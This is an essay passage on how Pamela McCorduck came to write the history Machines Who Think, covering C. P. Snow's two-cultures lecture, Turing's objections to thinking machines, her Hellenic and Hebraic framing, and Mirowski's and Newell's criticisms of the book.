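McCorduck began her account of how she came to AI with a lecture that C. P. Snow gave at Berkeley in the autumn of 1960, a few weeks before Feigenbaum offered her the job on the anthology. Snow, an English novelist who had trained as a scientist, spoke about what he called the two cultures. He argued that scientists and literary people could no longer talk to each other, and that literary people reserved the word "intellectuals" for themselves. He tested literary people by asking them to describe the second law of thermodynamics, which holds that disorder in a closed system tends to increase. The next day, the teacher of McCorduck's seminar on Virginia Woolf admitted that he did not even know the first law.

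The lecture electrified her. She was ignorant of most science and knew no science students, and Snow had explained why that was a loss. She accepted Feigenbaum's offer before she knew what the book was about, and she wrote that she connected the lecture with the job only in retrospect. The lecture therefore does not explain why she took the job, though it helps explain what the job came to mean to her and why her memoir begins where it does.

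She was drawn first to the researchers and only later to their machines. The pessimism of the post-war literature she was studying oppressed her, whereas the people around Feigenbaum and Feldman were openly hopeful and believed they were about to do something momentous. She was twenty and in love, and secretly felt the same way about the future. She was fascinated even though she thought intelligent computers were a ludicrous idea, and she later described herself as having started out as "a friendly skeptic".

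The job also gave her a first look at a publisher and a lasting friendship with Feigenbaum, but it taught her little about AI. To prepare for the history, McCorduck gave herself what she called a crash course in the field's literature, starting with the anthology.

The next book was Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), which argues that a simple creature in a complicated environment can behave in complicated ways. An ant's winding path, for instance, reflects the obstacles on the ground more than any plan the ant has. McCorduck thought both books were lucky choices because they set out fairly simple principles that later researchers would build on.

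This is the most direct link she recorded between the anthology and the history. She used the anthology as a textbook, as students elsewhere had for ten years. She presumably knew where to begin because she had worked on it earlier, but she still had to learn what was in it.

### Hostility and fear in the two books

In the preface to the anthology, Feigenbaum and Feldman said they had left out the social implications of intelligent machines and most speculation about them. This followed from their preference for results. Still, two of the papers they chose discuss why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine.

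One is Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which works through a series of objections to thinking machines, the first two about religion and fear. The religious objection is that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this put a limit on God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit. He argued that building such machines would no more usurp that power than having children does, because in both cases people would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

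Turing called the second objection "Heads in the Sand". It holds that thinking machines would have such dreadful consequences that we should hope they are impossible. Turing thought people rarely say this so openly but most of us feel it, because we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected intellectuals to feel it most strongly, since they value thinking more than others do. Instead of trying to refute the objection, he suggested that people who held it needed consolation.

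Turing was right that dreadful consequences are no evidence that thinking machines are impossible. But he didn't address whether the consequences would be dreadful, which someone who accepts that such machines are possible may still want to know.

Armer, who worked at RAND, was more worried about the effect of such attitudes on research. He asked people who were sure that machines could never think to tolerate work on the question, because he believed their hostility was hindering it, but he did not expect to change their minds. He also answered some of their arguments and proposed that intelligence is a continuum, with people and machines at different points on it. Saying that a machine had some intelligence would then be less threatening. Like Turing, he treated hostility mainly as an obstacle for researchers to overcome.

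McCorduck gave the subject far more space in *Machines Who Think*. Two chapters on critics and one on the ethics of AI take up about 65 of the book's roughly 350 pages. In the first, "Us and Them", she asks why AI provokes people to extremes and introduces Mortimer Taube, who wrote *Computers and Common Sense*, as the first "extremist". The second is about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that researchers had badly overestimated their progress. In the chapter on ethics, she asks whether people can create artificial intelligence and, if so, whether they should. She also reviews *Computer Power and Human Reason*, by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, and the replies to it.

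McCorduck's history covers some of the same programs as the anthology, but she asks different questions about them. Feigenbaum and Feldman printed the papers on chess and checkers as reports of what programs could do. McCorduck also wanted to know what game-playing programs meant to the public, and why they had made IBM, where Samuel worked, so nervous.

McCorduck organised the history of attitudes to artificial beings around a contrast between "Hellenic" and "Hebraic" views. The Hellenic view is one of delight, modelled on Homer, in whose work the god Hephaestus has robot attendants in his forge and the other gods find such machines useful. The Hebraic view is fear mixed with a sense of sacrilege, which she traced to the biblical commandment against graven images. She found it in stories of creations that escape their makers' control, such as those of the golem of Prague, Frankenstein's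 monster and the sorcerer's apprentice.

Turing's reply about usurping God's power is close to this second view, and McCorduck had pasted up his essay and then studied it again for the history. But there is no sign that she took the contrast from him. In the memoir, she traced the terms to Matthew Arnold's *Culture and Anarchy*, which she had read in her first year at Berkeley, so this part of the history owed more to her English degree than to her job in the business school. For years she had forgotten that she had borrowed the terms.

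The contrast works well for old stories but less well for arguments. It groups the fear of offending God with the fear of getting hurt, though a person may have only the second. Weizenbaum's argument does not fit easily under either heading. He argued that we should not give computers certain human tasks, especially those that call for compassion or judgment, even if computers can do them.

McCorduck herself leaned towards delight in AI. She wrote that in the 1970s she could not judge its scientific importance, but gave its researchers the benefit of the doubt because they were the most exciting people she had ever met. At the time, she thought that more intelligence was like more virtue, and that the field's only opponents were people who said it could not succeed. Forty years later, she could not explain why she had not foreseen that AI would bring human flaws with it.

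### A history from inside the field

Mirowski made the most searching criticism of *Machines Who Think* in a 2003 review for *AI Magazine*. He began with a compliment, writing that no later history had been more successful and that McCorduck's had given most of the others both their timeline and their story. *The Edge of Chaos*, a web page promoting her books, quotes the end of that sentence as praise, but the rest of the review is much less friendly.

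Mirowski called the history "internalist", meaning that it explains a field's development by the ideas of the people within it. McCorduck had presented AI as the fulfilment of an old Western dream and written that it "did not originate in the search for solutions to practical problems". Mirowski thought it largely did. In his view, AI split off from operations research, which uses mathematics to help armies and companies make decisions. Newell and Simon wanted to extend that work from routine problems to the ill-defined ones that generals and chief executives face.

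Mirowski argued that this would explain several things McCorduck had passed over, including the heavy military funding, the importance of RAND and the appearance of AI in business schools. He also complained that Simon's opinions dominated the book, from its emphasis on programs that manipulate symbols to its disdain for philosophers. McCorduck had admitted that her account was personal, but Mirowski said she had not revealed how much her friendships at Carnegie Mellon had influenced it.

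Mirowski had a stake in this argument because he had just published a book that stressed operations research. Some of his evidence is only suggestive, such as the resemblance between early AI programs and the mathematics of game theory. His best evidence comes from McCorduck's own tapes. In June 1975 Shaw told her that he had seen AI as a way of "going beyond the limits of operations research". She did not follow this up, and her history mentions operations research only twice, in passing.

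McCorduck's route into the field could well explain Simon's prominence in her history. Two of his former students had introduced her to AI. The first book she studied for the history was their anthology, in which they openly preferred cognitive models to neural networks, and the second was by Simon himself. He was also a close friend by the time she was writing. Her table of contents shows a trace of the anthology's bias, since she covered the perceptron in a chapter about "failed attempts" to liken computers to brains. This influence is an inference, and many people in AI in the 1970s would have said the same about neural networks without having worked for Simon's students.

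The same route makes McCorduck's neglect of operations research harder to explain. Simon often said that AI and operations research had developed together, so a writer who just followed him would have included it. McCorduck had also seen the practical side of AI herself, since Tonge's paper was among those she pasted up. Yet in her memoir she still called AI's arrival in a business school "a bit of historical contingency".

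Her education in literature is a likelier explanation. She came to the history with Homer and Frankenstein in mind, and expected her colleagues in the English department to find the story irresistible. Scheduling an assembly line would have been harder to fit into that story.

She did talk to people who thought the field was mistaken. Dreyfus and Weizenbaum are both among the thirty-six, though Taube, another critic, had died in 1965. But she had already sided against Weizenbaum. While she was at Stanford, he and Colby fell out over whether a computer should act as a therapist, and McCorduck agreed with Colby, who argued that many people in distress had nobody else to listen to them. She used Dreyfus as an example of a committed mind that "finds only what it expects to find", and added that scientists with the opposite commitment do the same.

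These interviews are evidence that she did not listen only to admirers of AI. They do not answer Mirowski's complaint about the field's origins, because Dreyfus and Weizenbaum were arguing about what computers could or should do. Shaw, who had helped write the Logic Theorist, was the one who offered her a different account of those origins.

Newell also thought that the book was too narrow. In three single-spaced pages, he told her that he liked her history better than any other, but that ignoring linguistics and psychology "distorts things improperly". She copied parts of his comments into her journal and quoted them in *A Turning Point*, a chapter of the memoir. An anonymous reviewer had earlier complained to her publisher that the manuscript was too full of personal reactions and opinions. That didn't trouble her, since she had called the book *A Personal Inquiry* in the subtitle. Newell's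 objection was harder to dismiss that way, and she noted in her journal that she had never meant to write a sweeping scholarly history.
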